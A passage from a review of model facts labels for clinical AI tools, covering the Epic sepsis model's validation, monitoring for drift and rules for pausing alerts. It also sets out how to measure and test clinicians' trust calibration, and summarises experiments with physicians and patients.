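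This study has several limits. Mingels and colleagues recruited people through their own networks and LinkedIn, and the interviewer already knew some of them. Eighteen of the 26 invited clinicians did not take part, eight of them for lack of time, so the study may have missed the busy clinicians a label most needs to reach. None of those interviewed worked in emergency or intensive care. Participants saw the formats in a fixed order, which may have affected their opinions, since people judge a second format against the first. The researchers also used bullet points in one example, prose in another and a table in the third, so a preference for a format could partly be a preference for its layout. Above all, participants described what they would like but did not use any of the documents to make a decision. Their complaints about missing information are therefore more informative than their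 ranking of the formats.

Readers can also like a page without understanding it. Mingels and colleagues cite a study by Frey and colleagues (2025) in which readers did not understand the label's table of performance and validation figures. Frey's team held a workshop where 24 people from different professions read the documentation for a sepsis model and understood, on average, 65% of it. Jargon, unexplained abbreviations, too little context and densely packed data made it hard to follow, and the participants asked for simpler language and visual aids.

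An average of 65% doesn't show whether everyone had trouble with the same parts. But the performance table is a bad part to misunderstand, because it shows how far to trust the model. The participants had moderate knowledge of AI (an average score of 40 out of 65) and the time a workshop allows, so staff on a busy ward would probably not do better.

### Pop-ups and locked inputs

Some of the Dutch AI experts thought it safest to build the label's limits into the software, by restricting what users can enter or blocking predictions for patients outside the model's scope. Mingels and colleagues describe a case where this might have helped. Developers built INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool, to estimate the risk that breast cancer would return in patients who had completed curative treatment. Others then used it to help decide on the first treatment, and the recommendations were inadequate. Requiring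 users to enter the date treatment ended would have made this mistake harder.

The clinicians disagreed about locks. One pointed out that some people in their sixties function like people over 80, while some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests, and wanted to let the clinician decide. This is a fair objection to a strict age limit, since a model trained on patients up to 70 is unlikely to fail suddenly at 72. The objection is much weaker for a sepsis model that nobody has tested in intensive care, because a doctor who knows the patient well still doesn't know how accurate the model is there. A hospital could reasonably block the score in untested settings that the software can recognize, such as a particular ward, and show a notice when a patient is just outside an age range.

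Blocked scores also need an explanation. Epic advises against using scores from version 2 of its sepsis model in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, because these patients met the sepsis criteria before they had a usable score. A nurse could mistake an empty box for a low risk. Displaying "No score yet: waiting for blood count" would prevent this.

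The experts also suggested pop-ups when someone uses a model out of scope. Some clinicians expected that staff, tired of pop-ups, would not read or obey them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. Staff who ignore the alerts would probably also ignore most pop-ups about how to use them.

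### The Epic sepsis model

A well-placed label can still give figures that are wrong for the hospital. The best-known example is the first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018. In 2021, a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with Epic's figure of 0.76 to 0.83.

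The results at the alert threshold were worse than the AUC might suggest. The model flagged 6,971 of the stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the study's sensitivity as 33%, its specificity as 83% and its PPV as 12%.

Even the low PPV overstates how useful the alerts were. Most of the flagged patients who had sepsis were already getting antibiotics in time. Only 183 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics. So of every 100 flagged patients, about 12 had sepsis and fewer than 3 might have been treated sooner because of the alert. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert might have helped. A hospital that already treats sepsis promptly could print this figure on the label beside the PPV.

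Singh told Michigan Medicine that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes, which Singh considered imprecise. A vendor's sheet can therefore be correct under its own definition and still mislead the hospital that relies on it. Tuttle and colleagues report that outside tests of the first version found AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital with only Epic's sheet could not have known where in this range its own results would fall.

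Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, while the second is trained on local data and predicts sepsis as defined by a standard clinical definition. Wong and colleagues compared the two at four health systems, and the new version did better at all of them. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, the old version's PPV was between 7% and 14%, and the new one's was between 13% and 26%. Epic's own AUCs for version 2 (0.83 to 0.86) were close to the independent ones (0.82 to 0.92), so a vendor's figures can be reliable. The study was not designed to test whether the new version saves lives.

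By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using version 2 of its sepsis model, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the original. A label that says only "Epic sepsis model" could describe either. Both versions were in wide use for about three years before a large independent test appeared. TechTarget describes a review that found 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites. Most hospitals that use these tools therefore have no published test of their own and need to do one.

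### Testing before launch

The safest way to get local figures is a silent run, in which staff can't see the model's scores. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes Duke's oversight process for clinical algorithms, in which a silent run follows tests on past data.

The length of the run depends on the number of cases. Suppose the invented hospital with 5% sepsis admits 10,000 patients a year. After about ten weeks, it would have 2,000 admissions and 100 cases of sepsis. If the model catches 60 of these, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 50% to 69%. That's precise enough to decide whether to launch the model, but not to compare wards. A hospital with a fifth as many admissions would need about a year to collect the same number of cases.

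Replacing an existing model is more awkward. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of Epic's model silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so version 2 took over the alerts while version 1 kept calculating in the background. Another hospital could do the reverse, leaving the old alerts on while it tests the new model silently. The new model's first label would then contain figures that its own alerts had not influenced.

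Each site needs its own label, even when several sites buy the same product. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study adjusted version 2 to their own past patients before launch, so the same product name now covers many slightly different models. The study could not show how well the product works without this adjustment, so a hospital that skips it can't use the published figures. Even a label for a whole health system may be too broad. Emory's results combine six academic and community hospitals, and the nine-hospital study that the University of Michigan described is a reason to give each hospital's nurses their own figures.

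### Versions, owners and committees

Sendak and colleagues want every user to be able to see which version of the label is current and what has changed. The version number should cover more than the model's code, because a different alert threshold or a new rule for muting repeat alerts changes what clinicians experience even if the model stays the same. A new laboratory machine that reports results slightly differently can also change what they experience.

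*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that hospitals reassess a tool after changes of this kind, and that they keep their own record of the version in use instead of relying on the vendor's. A useful entry in that record is short and describes the effect on clinicians:

"Version 2.1, 3 March. Alert threshold lowered from 30 to 25. Alerts per day: 19, was 12. Right alerts per 100: 16, was 21."

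Few people will check a list of changes without a reason. Rahman and colleagues found that explanations matter less to clinicians once they are familiar with a tool. If the same is true of labels, experienced users are the least likely to notice that a label has changed. The hospital should send them a message when a change affects how they should respond to an alert, and leave minor corrections to the list. It would also help to print a date by which the figures must be checked again, so that clinicians can see when a label has expired.

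Sendak and colleagues propose a committee to oversee these tools, like those that oversee medicines, and *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* also recommends a named clinician who is accountable for each tool. Before launch, the committee approves which patients are eligible, which uses are prohibited, what to measure and how often to review it, and how staff should report problems. Vendors may supply documents and updates, but the hospital remains responsible for allowing the tool's use.

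*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that Duke's oversight process covered 52 models when its designers published it. A committee that reviewed each model every three months would have four reviews a week, so it makes more sense for software to compare routine figures with agreed limits and for the committee to handle the exceptions.

### Noticing that a model has drifted

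A model's performance can deteriorate even if the model stays the same, because the patients or the way staff treat and record them have changed. This is usually called drift or dataset shift, and it can be sudden. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused alerts from Epic's sepsis model because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests dataset shift as a possible cause, but points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. Alerts may also increase simply because more patients are very sick.

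Drift can also be too slow for anyone on a ward to notice. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers trained a sepsis model on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period.

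*Augmentation or erosion?* argues that clinicians can't judge a model's calibration because they see alerts one patient at a time. Michigan's nurses did notice too many alerts, so staff reports are worth collecting. But they could not have noticed a fall in sensitivity, because a patient the model misses produces no alert. To detect one, someone has to search the records for missed cases.

How often a hospital can check each measure depends on the data the measure needs. The hospital can count alerts every day without knowing who turned out to have sepsis. PPV takes longer because the hospital has to wait for outcomes, and sensitivity and calibration take longest because they also require data on unflagged patients. CHAI's testing guide for sepsis models therefore has an entry for the monitoring interval under each measure. Duke's template also has monitoring fields, but the hospital has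 to supply the limits.

Those limits should allow for chance. The invented hospital gets about 125 alerts a month, of which 25 should be correct. The number will usually vary between 16 and 34 by chance alone, so a month with 18 correct alerts doesn't show that the model has got worse. A month with fewer than 13 would be hard to explain by chance.

The hospital should compare the results with a fixed standard as well as with last month's. If a model gets slightly worse each month, every comparison with the month before looks harmless. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for overseeing medical AI that changes over time, uses minimum values and a fixed reference level. Each new version gets one of four decisions: approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. In a test with a sepsis model, the sixth round led to conditional approval because of drift between sites. The seventh led to clinical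 review because performance had fallen below the reference level.

### When to switch a model off

Pausing alerts in an emergency is easier if the hospital has decided beforehand who may do it and why. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends setting an alert budget before launch, such as a maximum number of alerts per clinician per shift. If alerts keep increasing but staff don't take proportionately more action, the hospital should adjust the model, redesign the workflow or consider withdrawing the tool.

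For the invented hospital, reasonable rules might look like this:

| What the hospital finds | What it does | What the label shows |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts double within a week | The sepsis lead checks a sample the same day and may pause the alerts | "Under review since 4 May" |
| Fewer than 16 of 125 alerts are right in a month | The committee looks for a cause and considers recalibrating the model | The new figure and its date |
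| Fewer than 1 in 10 alerts is right in a month | The sepsis lead switches the alerts off until the committee has met | "Switched off on 1 June" |
| The vendor updates the model | The hospital tests the update silently before using it | A new version number and new figures |

The limits are only examples, and a hospital with few sepsis cases would have to count over several months. It also needs a rule for missed cases, because the PPV can stay at 20% while the model finds a smaller and smaller share of the patients with sepsis. A quarterly check of the sensitivity would reveal that decline.

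When the alerts are switched off, nurses who have worked with the model for a year may take the lack of an alert to mean a patient is safe. The notice should therefore appear where the score used to be and tell staff how to screen for sepsis until the model returns: "Sepsis alerts are off. No alert does not mean low risk. Use the paper checklist."

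## How to test whether a label improves trust calibration

To find out whether an up-to-date label one click from the score changes how far clinicians rely on the model, researchers have to compare clinicians who have the label with clinicians who don't. They also have to choose which outcomes to measure, because a label can improve one common outcome and worsen another.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

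*Stated trust* is what clinicians report on a questionnaire, for example by rating the statement "I believe in the system". It is easy to collect, and most studies of trust use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Of those 57, 41 used self-reports, 17 observed behavior, and only six measured whether trust matched the AI's correctness. What clinicians report can differ from what they do. In the experiment reported in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), nurses and physicians trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

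*Agreement* is how often the clinician's final decision matches the model's output. It includes matches where the output was wrong, so whether high agreement is good or dangerous depends on how accurate the model is.

*Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. It takes two rates to describe:

overreliance rate = wrong outputs followed / all wrong outputs

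underreliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

*Decision accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are right. It is the measure closest to what patients need, but it also depends on the clinicians' skill and the difficulty of the cases.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance in some form. Sixteen reported accuracy and 13 reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. Without the underreliance rate, it's hard to tell whether a label improves calibration or just makes people rely on the model less, even when it is right.

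### Two labels and 100 cases

Suppose clinicians judge 100 yes-or-no cases, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and the model is right in 80 of them. These figures are invented:

| | No label | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was right (of 80) | 72 | 56 | 72 |
| Followed the model when it was wrong (of 20) | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Agreed with the model (of 100) | 86 | 66 | 80 |
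| Underreliance rate | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 78 | 66 | 84 |

There are only two possible answers, so a clinician who rejects a wrong answer chooses the correct one. Without a label, clinicians therefore make 72 + 6 = 78 correct decisions.

Label A has a general warning, such as "This model makes mistakes. Use with caution." It reduces overreliance from 70% to 50%, but clinicians reject 16 more right answers and only four more wrong ones, so they make 12 more mistakes overall. Researchers who measured only overreliance would miss this and report a success. The label makes clinicians warier of all answers without helping them tell which ones to doubt. With or without it, they follow right answers 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

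Only Label B improves trust calibration. It makes clinicians warier only where the model fails, and the gap grows to 50 points. They also outperform the model, which would get 80 right on its own.

A trial's mix of cases can hide the harm from Label A. Researchers often include many model errors, because overreliance is hard to measure without them. Choudhury and colleagues, for example, used 10 right and 11 wrong recommendations in each set. If the invented trial had 50 right and 50 wrong outputs, and clinicians followed them at the same rates as before, they would make 60 right decisions both without a label and with Label A, so the label would look harmless. Researchers can include extra errors, but they should recalculate accuracy for the mix that clinicians will see at work.

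Accuracy can also rise without better trust calibration, because when a model is usually right, people can score better simply by following it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. A trial therefore has to test whether the label changes how often clinicians follow right advice differently from how often they follow wrong advice.

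### The answer before the advice

Without a label, clinicians in the example made the same mistake as the model 14 times, but the model may have caused only some of those mistakes. One group of clinicians might have been wrong in two of the 14 cases before seeing the model's output, then changed 12 right answers to wrong ones. Another group might have already been wrong in 12 cases and changed only two right answers to wrong ones. Both groups have an overreliance rate of 70%, but the second hardly relied on the model, so making its members more skeptical would prevent few mistakes.

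To tell the groups apart, researchers need each clinician's answer before the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define reliance only for cases where the person and the AI first disagree. It is the chance that the person ends up with the AI's answer. Two common measures also separate these cases by who was right:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right.
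- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong.

The difference can reverse a study's conclusion. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge skin lesions before and after seeing AI advice. The advice was wrong 1,115 times, and 625 of the final answers in those cases were also wrong, or 56%. That looks like serious overreliance. But 543 of the 625 had been wrong from the start. The dermatologists abandoned only 82 of their 569 right answers (14%), and when the advice was right they corrected only 10% of their wrong ones. Their main problem was underreliance. (Küper and colleagues counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of these "wrong" answers were really unsure ones.)

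Asking clinicians for a first answer changes their behavior. *Who Goes First?* (2022) reports that veterinary radiologists who had to record a provisional answer agreed less with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. The procedure therefore has an effect a little like Label A's. One solution is to ask only a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each arm for first answers. Researchers can calculate reliance from that half and use the other half to check whether the label has a similar effect on accuracy when no first answer is requested.

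### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of case, and a doctor is right 70% of the time. The doctor should normally follow the model, and will sometimes be wrong as a result. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes *outcome-graded* reliance, judged by whether the AI turned out to be right, from *strategy-graded* reliance, judged by whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person. Fok and Weld prefer the second, because a decision can be sensible even if bad luck makes it turn out wrong.

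The overreliance rate measures how often clinicians follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Following such advice can be reasonable given what they knew at the time, so the target isn't zero. The rate is still useful for comparing study arms that see the same cases, since bad luck affects them all equally. But researchers should also report how often clinicians overrode the model when the available information favored doing so.

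For alerts, researchers need to decide in advance what counts as following one. If one sepsis alert in five is right, a physician who gives antibiotics to all five patients without examining them is relying on the model too much, but a physician who examines all five is not. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a report of a randomized trial, describes trust calibration as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of recommendations. A trial of an alert label could measure scrutiny by recording which results a physician checks before treating.

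Measuring either rate also requires knowing the right answers. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports overreliance of 15.6% on 50 images scored against their original labels, and 7.8% on the 27 unambiguous images scored against an independent radiologist standard. On those 27 images, switching to the new standard changed 101 cases from apparent overreliance to appropriate reliance, and 51 from appropriate reliance to overreliance. By these counts, the new standard explains a little under half of the fall, and leaving out the ambiguous images explains the rest.

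### What a fixed page can change

A label is the same for every patient, but the model's reliability isn't. To follow the model for the patient in bed 4 and doubt it for the patient in bed 5, a clinician needs some difference between the two patients. A label can therefore help case by case only if the clinician can match part of it to the patient:

- A scope warning, such as "not tested in intensive care", matches the patient's ward.
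- A subgroup figure, such as "misses about two in three sepsis cases in patients under 34", matches the patient's age.
- A risk band, such as "above 20%, the real risk is lower than the risk shown", matches the score on the screen.

An AUC or a general call for caution applies equally to every case, so it can raise or lower clinicians' overall trust in the model but can't show them in which cases to trust it more or less.

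Fok and Weld similarly argue that someone who decides whether to follow an AI only from its past performance can do no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate. To do better, the person has to use details of the case or of the AI's answer. Their example is a camera's automatic exposure, which experienced photographers override in snowy landscapes because they know it fails there.

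There is some direct evidence that such information helps. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told some participants how accurate the AI was on two kinds of case it handled badly. This could improve the joint accuracy of person and AI, partly because participants also relied on the AI more in the other cases. Their stated trust did not change significantly, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the benefit. However, the participants were online workers who saw each description beside the cases it applied to, whereas a clinician with a label has to remember the warning and notice when it applies.

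How many mistakes a warning can prevent depends on how many of the model's errors it covers. Label B prevents six mistakes. Without a label, clinicians followed 70% of the model's 20 errors, so the groups Label B warns about must contain at least nine of those errors. If they contained only five, clinicians who responded perfectly to the warning would still avoid only three or four mistakes, because the other errors look like ordinary cases.

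A warning can also do harm if it leads clinicians to rely on their own judgment when the model is more accurate. Suppose the model is right for 60% of young patients. Clinicians should trust it less for these patients if they are right for 75% on their own, but not if they are right for only 55%. A label doesn't normally include clinicians' own accuracy, so a trial should measure it with a small extra group of clinicians who judge the cases without the model.

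### Is it enough to correct the overall level of trust?

Many clinicians trust a model too much or too little overall, and correcting this is worthwhile even if they still can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. The benefit varies greatly, however. In the first example, a label that persuaded clinicians to follow the model every time would raise right decisions from 78 to 80. Suppose instead that a model is right in only 55 of 100 cases, and clinicians who would be right in 75 on their own follow it every time. A label that persuaded them to ignore it would prevent 20 mistakes. Hospitals can badly overestimate a model, as happened with the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

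Guo and colleagues offer a way to measure the two kinds of benefit separately. They call the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely *reliance loss*, and the loss from following it in the wrong cases *discrimination loss*. When they reanalyzed an experiment with law school admission questions, people had relied on the AI too much overall, but most of their loss came from following it in the wrong cases. However, the experiment's designers had chosen an AI about as accurate as the participants, which makes the overall level of reliance matter less.

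Their reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews fits less well with the argument about fixed pages. People who knew the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw highlighted words instead. The single figure seems to have helped them choose when to follow the AI, perhaps because they combined it with their own confidence. Someone who knows that a model is right 80% of the time can follow it when they are less than 80% sure of their own answer, and keep their own answer otherwise. So an overall figure may help clinicians case by case, if they judge their own certainty well.

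The overall figure probably helps most when clinicians start with badly mistaken beliefs. Once those are corrected, further improvement has to come mainly from warnings and figures that clinicians can match to patients.

### A trial of three arms

A sound trial would randomly assign clinicians to no label, a label without a calibration sentence, or the same label with one. It has to randomize clinicians rather than cases, because a clinician who has read the label for one case would still remember it in the next. The participants should be people who would use the model at work. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, who may not know enough to recognize a patient outside the model's scope.

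Each clinician could judge 40 written cases in random order. Thirty would be within the model's scope, and the model would be right in 24 of them, to match the 80% accuracy stated on the label. The other ten would be outside its scope, and the model would be right in five. If the label works as intended, clinicians should rely on the model less in those ten cases, but not much less in the other 30.

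The calibration sentence can help only if some of the displayed risks are wrong. To test it, the trial should ask for a risk estimate as well as a decision. The *weight of advice* measures how far the estimate moves toward the model's figure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a doctor's estimate goes from 8% to 14% after the model shows 20%, the weight of advice is 6 / 12 = 0.5. But if patients the model scores at 20% really have a risk of 10%, the doctor should have moved only to about 10%, a weight of 0.17. In this case, a good label would reduce the weight of advice.

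The software should record who opens the label, when, and for how long. The main analysis should still compare all participants by the group they were randomized to, whether or not they opened the label, because people who choose to open it may be more careful anyway. If the label reduces overreliance by 10 points among readers and only 30% open it, the average reduction is 3 points. Comprehension questions, such as "Of 100 alerts, how many are right?", should come after the last case, because participants would learn the label's contents from earlier questions.

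The trial also needs more people than the number of answers suggests. One hundred clinicians judging 40 cases give 4,000 answers, but clinicians who trust the model on one case tend to trust it on others, so the answers aren't independent. Only the 11 cases where the model is wrong count toward the overreliance rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 70% to 60%, a trial would need about 350 independent answers per arm. If answers from the same clinician have a correlation of 0.1, it would need twice as many answers, which takes about 65 clinicians per arm. The analysis should also allow for differences between cases, as Choudhury and colleagues' analysis of trust did, because one unusually misleading X-ray could distort the result.

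A small trial can easily miss a real effect. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tested prompting physicians to consider whether an AI's list of diagnoses included the right one, with ten physicians in each group. They found no significant difference in accuracy, but the confidence interval ran from about 4 percentage points better with the prompt to 13 worse. They estimated that the next trial would need about 158 participants.

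Finally, clinicians in the trial need to see the model make mistakes. If a model is right 80% of the time and users learn the outcomes, about nine in ten users will see an error in their first ten cases. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which trust collapsed after errors, even though the system was performing as well as expected. A label that states the error rate might soften this reaction. To test that, the trial could give clinicians feedback after the first 40 cases and bring them back a few weeks later for another set. The important comparison is how often each arm still follows the model when it is right.

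Flaws in a trial would show up in its results in different ways:

| Flaw | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The model is nearly always right in the chosen cases | Whichever label raises trust most looks best |
| No cases outside the model's scope | The scope warnings appear to do nothing |
| No first answers | The "overreliance" includes mistakes that clinicians would have made without the model |
| All displayed risks are accurate | The two label arms look the same |
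| The analysis treats every answer as independent | Confidence intervals are too narrow, and an apparent effect disappears with new clinicians |
| Clinicians never learn when the model was wrong | A benefit in the trial may fade on the ward |
| No record of who opened the label | Nobody can tell a useless label from an unread one |

Even a sound trial may find no difference between the arms. If few clinicians opened the label, the hospital should first try putting it somewhere else. If they opened it but failed the questions, the label needs simpler wording. If they answered correctly and still followed the model's wrong answers, the label may not have included anything they could match to those patients, or they may have been too busy to use what they knew. Testing the same warning, displayed with the records of the patients it applies to, would help separate these explanations.

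## What experiments with clinicians have found

Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing clinicians with and without a model facts label, or a model card for a clinical tool. Sendak and colleagues called for rigorous testing when they proposed the label in 2020, and in 2026 Mingels and colleagues still described it as not thoroughly tested. The evidence therefore comes from experiments on the kinds of information a label contains, such as a stated accuracy or a warning about the training data, and on other aids shown beside a model's output. Nearly all of these experiments used written cases, and some recruited members of the public instead of clinicians.

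### A short text about the model, shown to 32 physicians

The closest test of a label's content comes from Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*. In early 2023 they asked 32 physicians, mostly trainees, to choose between two treatments, called red and blue, for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For each patient, the physicians saw three things in order:

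1. the results of a simulated clinical trial, which always showed longer survival with red;
2. a simulated model's predictions for that patient, which often disagreed with the trial;
3. a short text about the model.

The text resembled two entries on a label. It stated whether the training data included patients like this one and gave results from an external test, including an AUC of 0.92 for predicting side effects. The physicians chose a treatment after each step. Once they had seen the predictions, they also rated the model's reliability from 1 to 10.

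The predictions changed 154 of the 384 choices (40%). The text changed only 40 (10%), but its effect depended on whether the model suited the patient:

| | Similar patients in the training data (8 scenarios) | No similar patients (4 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reliability rating before the text | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Average reliability rating after the text | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Treatment choices that changed after the text | 15 of 256 (6%) | 25 of 128 (20%) |

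Physicians who read that the model had no experience with such patients trusted it less, and 23 of their 25 changes were away from the treatment it favored. They mostly kept their choices for the other patients. A label should have this kind of effect, but the effect on treatment was weak. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the fall in ratings was statistically significant in three of the four scenarios, but the change in treatment was not significant in any.

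The gap between ratings and choices was widest for one patient who was too ill to have qualified for the trial. He also had kidney disease, which was missing from the training data. On the trial results alone, 25 physicians chose red. After the model predicted no survival benefit from red, 30 chose blue. Then they read that the training data contained nobody like him, and 29 still chose blue, although the average rating of the model fell from 5.6 to 4.8. Choosing blue wasn't necessarily wrong, since the trial didn't apply to him either.

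Six physicians discussed this patient in interviews. One saw the warning about the training data as "a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance", and said the tool's honesty about it made them more confident. But the performance figures came from myeloma patients in general, so they didn't measure how well the tool worked for people with kidney disease in particular. Printing a high AUC beside a warning can evidently lead a reader to dismiss the warning.

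The physicians also reacted to a test that 20 of the 32 couldn't correctly describe. In three scenarios, they learned whether the model had reproduced the trial's results on a matched group of past patients. In one, the average reliability rating rose from 6.8 to 7.3 when the model passed this test and fell to 5.1 when it failed. This is partly reassuring, because it suggests that a label can report a test's result without teaching the method. But the same physicians would probably have been just as impressed by a badly designed test.

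The experiment can't show whether the text made reliance more appropriate, because the invented patients had no correct treatment. It also had no comparison group that didn't see the text. Physicians who had already chosen twice may have been reluctant to change again, so a label they read first could have a larger effect. However, the text had an advantage over a label because it told physicians directly whether the model suited the patient, rather than leaving them to work that out.

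These results suggest that a label's warning should name the patient groups missing from the training data and add that the accuracy figures may not apply to them.

### Labels shown to patients

Another experiment tested what the researchers called AI labels on patients instead of clinicians. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) asked 340 US patients to imagine a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The participants compared 16 pairs of labels and chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight items, including whether the reported accuracy was high or low and whether regulatory approval was mentioned.

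High performance, regulatory approval, checks by a health professional, and a benefit over usual care raised the chance that a patient would trust a device by 14.1 to 19.3 percentage points, and raised acceptance by 13.3 to 17.9 points. Information about data privacy and safety management had less influence.

These results can't show whether patients' trust was well calibrated, because the device doesn't exist and so has no true error rate. Trusting a device more because it is more accurate makes sense if the figures are true. But mentioning regulatory approval also raised trust, even though patients can't tell from approval how often an alert is wrong.

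The experiment isn't evidence about clinicians either, because its participants were patients deciding whether they would use a device at all. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert has to decide what to do for one patient, whose chart and symptoms may contradict the alert.

The main lesson for clinical labels is not to choose entries by how much they raise trust. A vendor who did that would keep the approval notice and have little reason to include the warnings.

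### Stated accuracy and experience

Most labels give at least one figure for overall accuracy. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe both affect how much they trust it, and that the observed accuracy can change the effect of the stated figure. The experiment was not about medicine, but the same question arises on a ward, where clinicians may read a label once and then see hundreds of alerts.

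A printed figure can at least influence people's first impressions. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants compared two models described with percentages and trusted the one with the higher validation accuracy more. The difference was fairly large, about 0.7 standard deviations, but trust was measured by questionnaire, so the result doesn't show whether people would have followed the better model more often.

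Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested what happens when people read about a model's limitations and then see it at work. They showed 418 members of the UK public 15 AI assessments of skin lesions each. Every assessment included a melanoma score, a score for how familiar the type of image was to the model, and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Participants first received one of five introductions, assigned at random. One had no example predictions, one had confident examples, one had unconfident examples, and one had both. The fifth had both and also included an explanation that slightly rotating or blurring a photo could change the result considerably.

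The introductions made little difference. The groups' scores on the general trust questionnaire did not differ after the researchers adjusted for participants' existing attitudes. In some analyses but not others, the group that read about the limitations rated individual cases differently from the group that saw no examples. Whether the examples were favorable or unfavorable had no detectable effect.

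Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductions they read. The five groups of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust in individual assessments was calibrated, and the introductions explained about 3% more. But part of this gap probably comes from how calibration was measured, which was as the distance between a person's trust and the model's accuracy on the cases that person saw. If everyone rated their trust at 70 out of 100 regardless of what they saw, people who saw the model get 70% of cases right would look perfectly calibrated, and people who saw it get 50% right would look 20 points off, although neither group had learned anything. The two effects were much closer in the unadjusted trust ratings, where the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions a further 5.4%.

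Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because the participants didn't know the correct diagnoses. They could notice that an assessment looked odd but couldn't tell whether it was wrong. Clinicians have more information, since they can examine the patient and often learn the outcome, but a nurse who calls a physician about an alert may never hear whether the patient had sepsis.

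A hospital therefore shouldn't expect a printed accuracy figure to control clinicians' trust for long, or expect experience to correct that trust. It could send staff a regular count from their own ward to compare with the figure on the label, such as "Last month 22 of 118 alerts were right, and the model missed 15 patients with sepsis."

### Confidence scores and better-calibrated risks

Some tools show how sure the model is about each prediction. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust, but that this wasn't enough to improve their decisions. They suggested that improvement may also depend on whether the person knows things the model doesn't. A doctor who learns that a model is unsure about a patient needs some other way to judge the case in order to do better than the model.

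*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) studied a question relevant to labels, which is whether non-experts act differently when the risks they see are accurate. Making the risks accurate by calibrating the model was not enough to bring people's decisions into line with its predictions. The match improved when the researchers adjusted the calibrated scores again using prospect theory, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people distort probabilities when they make decisions. For example, people tend to give small risks too much weight and near-certainties too little.

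A trust questionnaire would not have detected this change, because participants' answers about whether they trusted the model more didn't depend on which scores they had seen.

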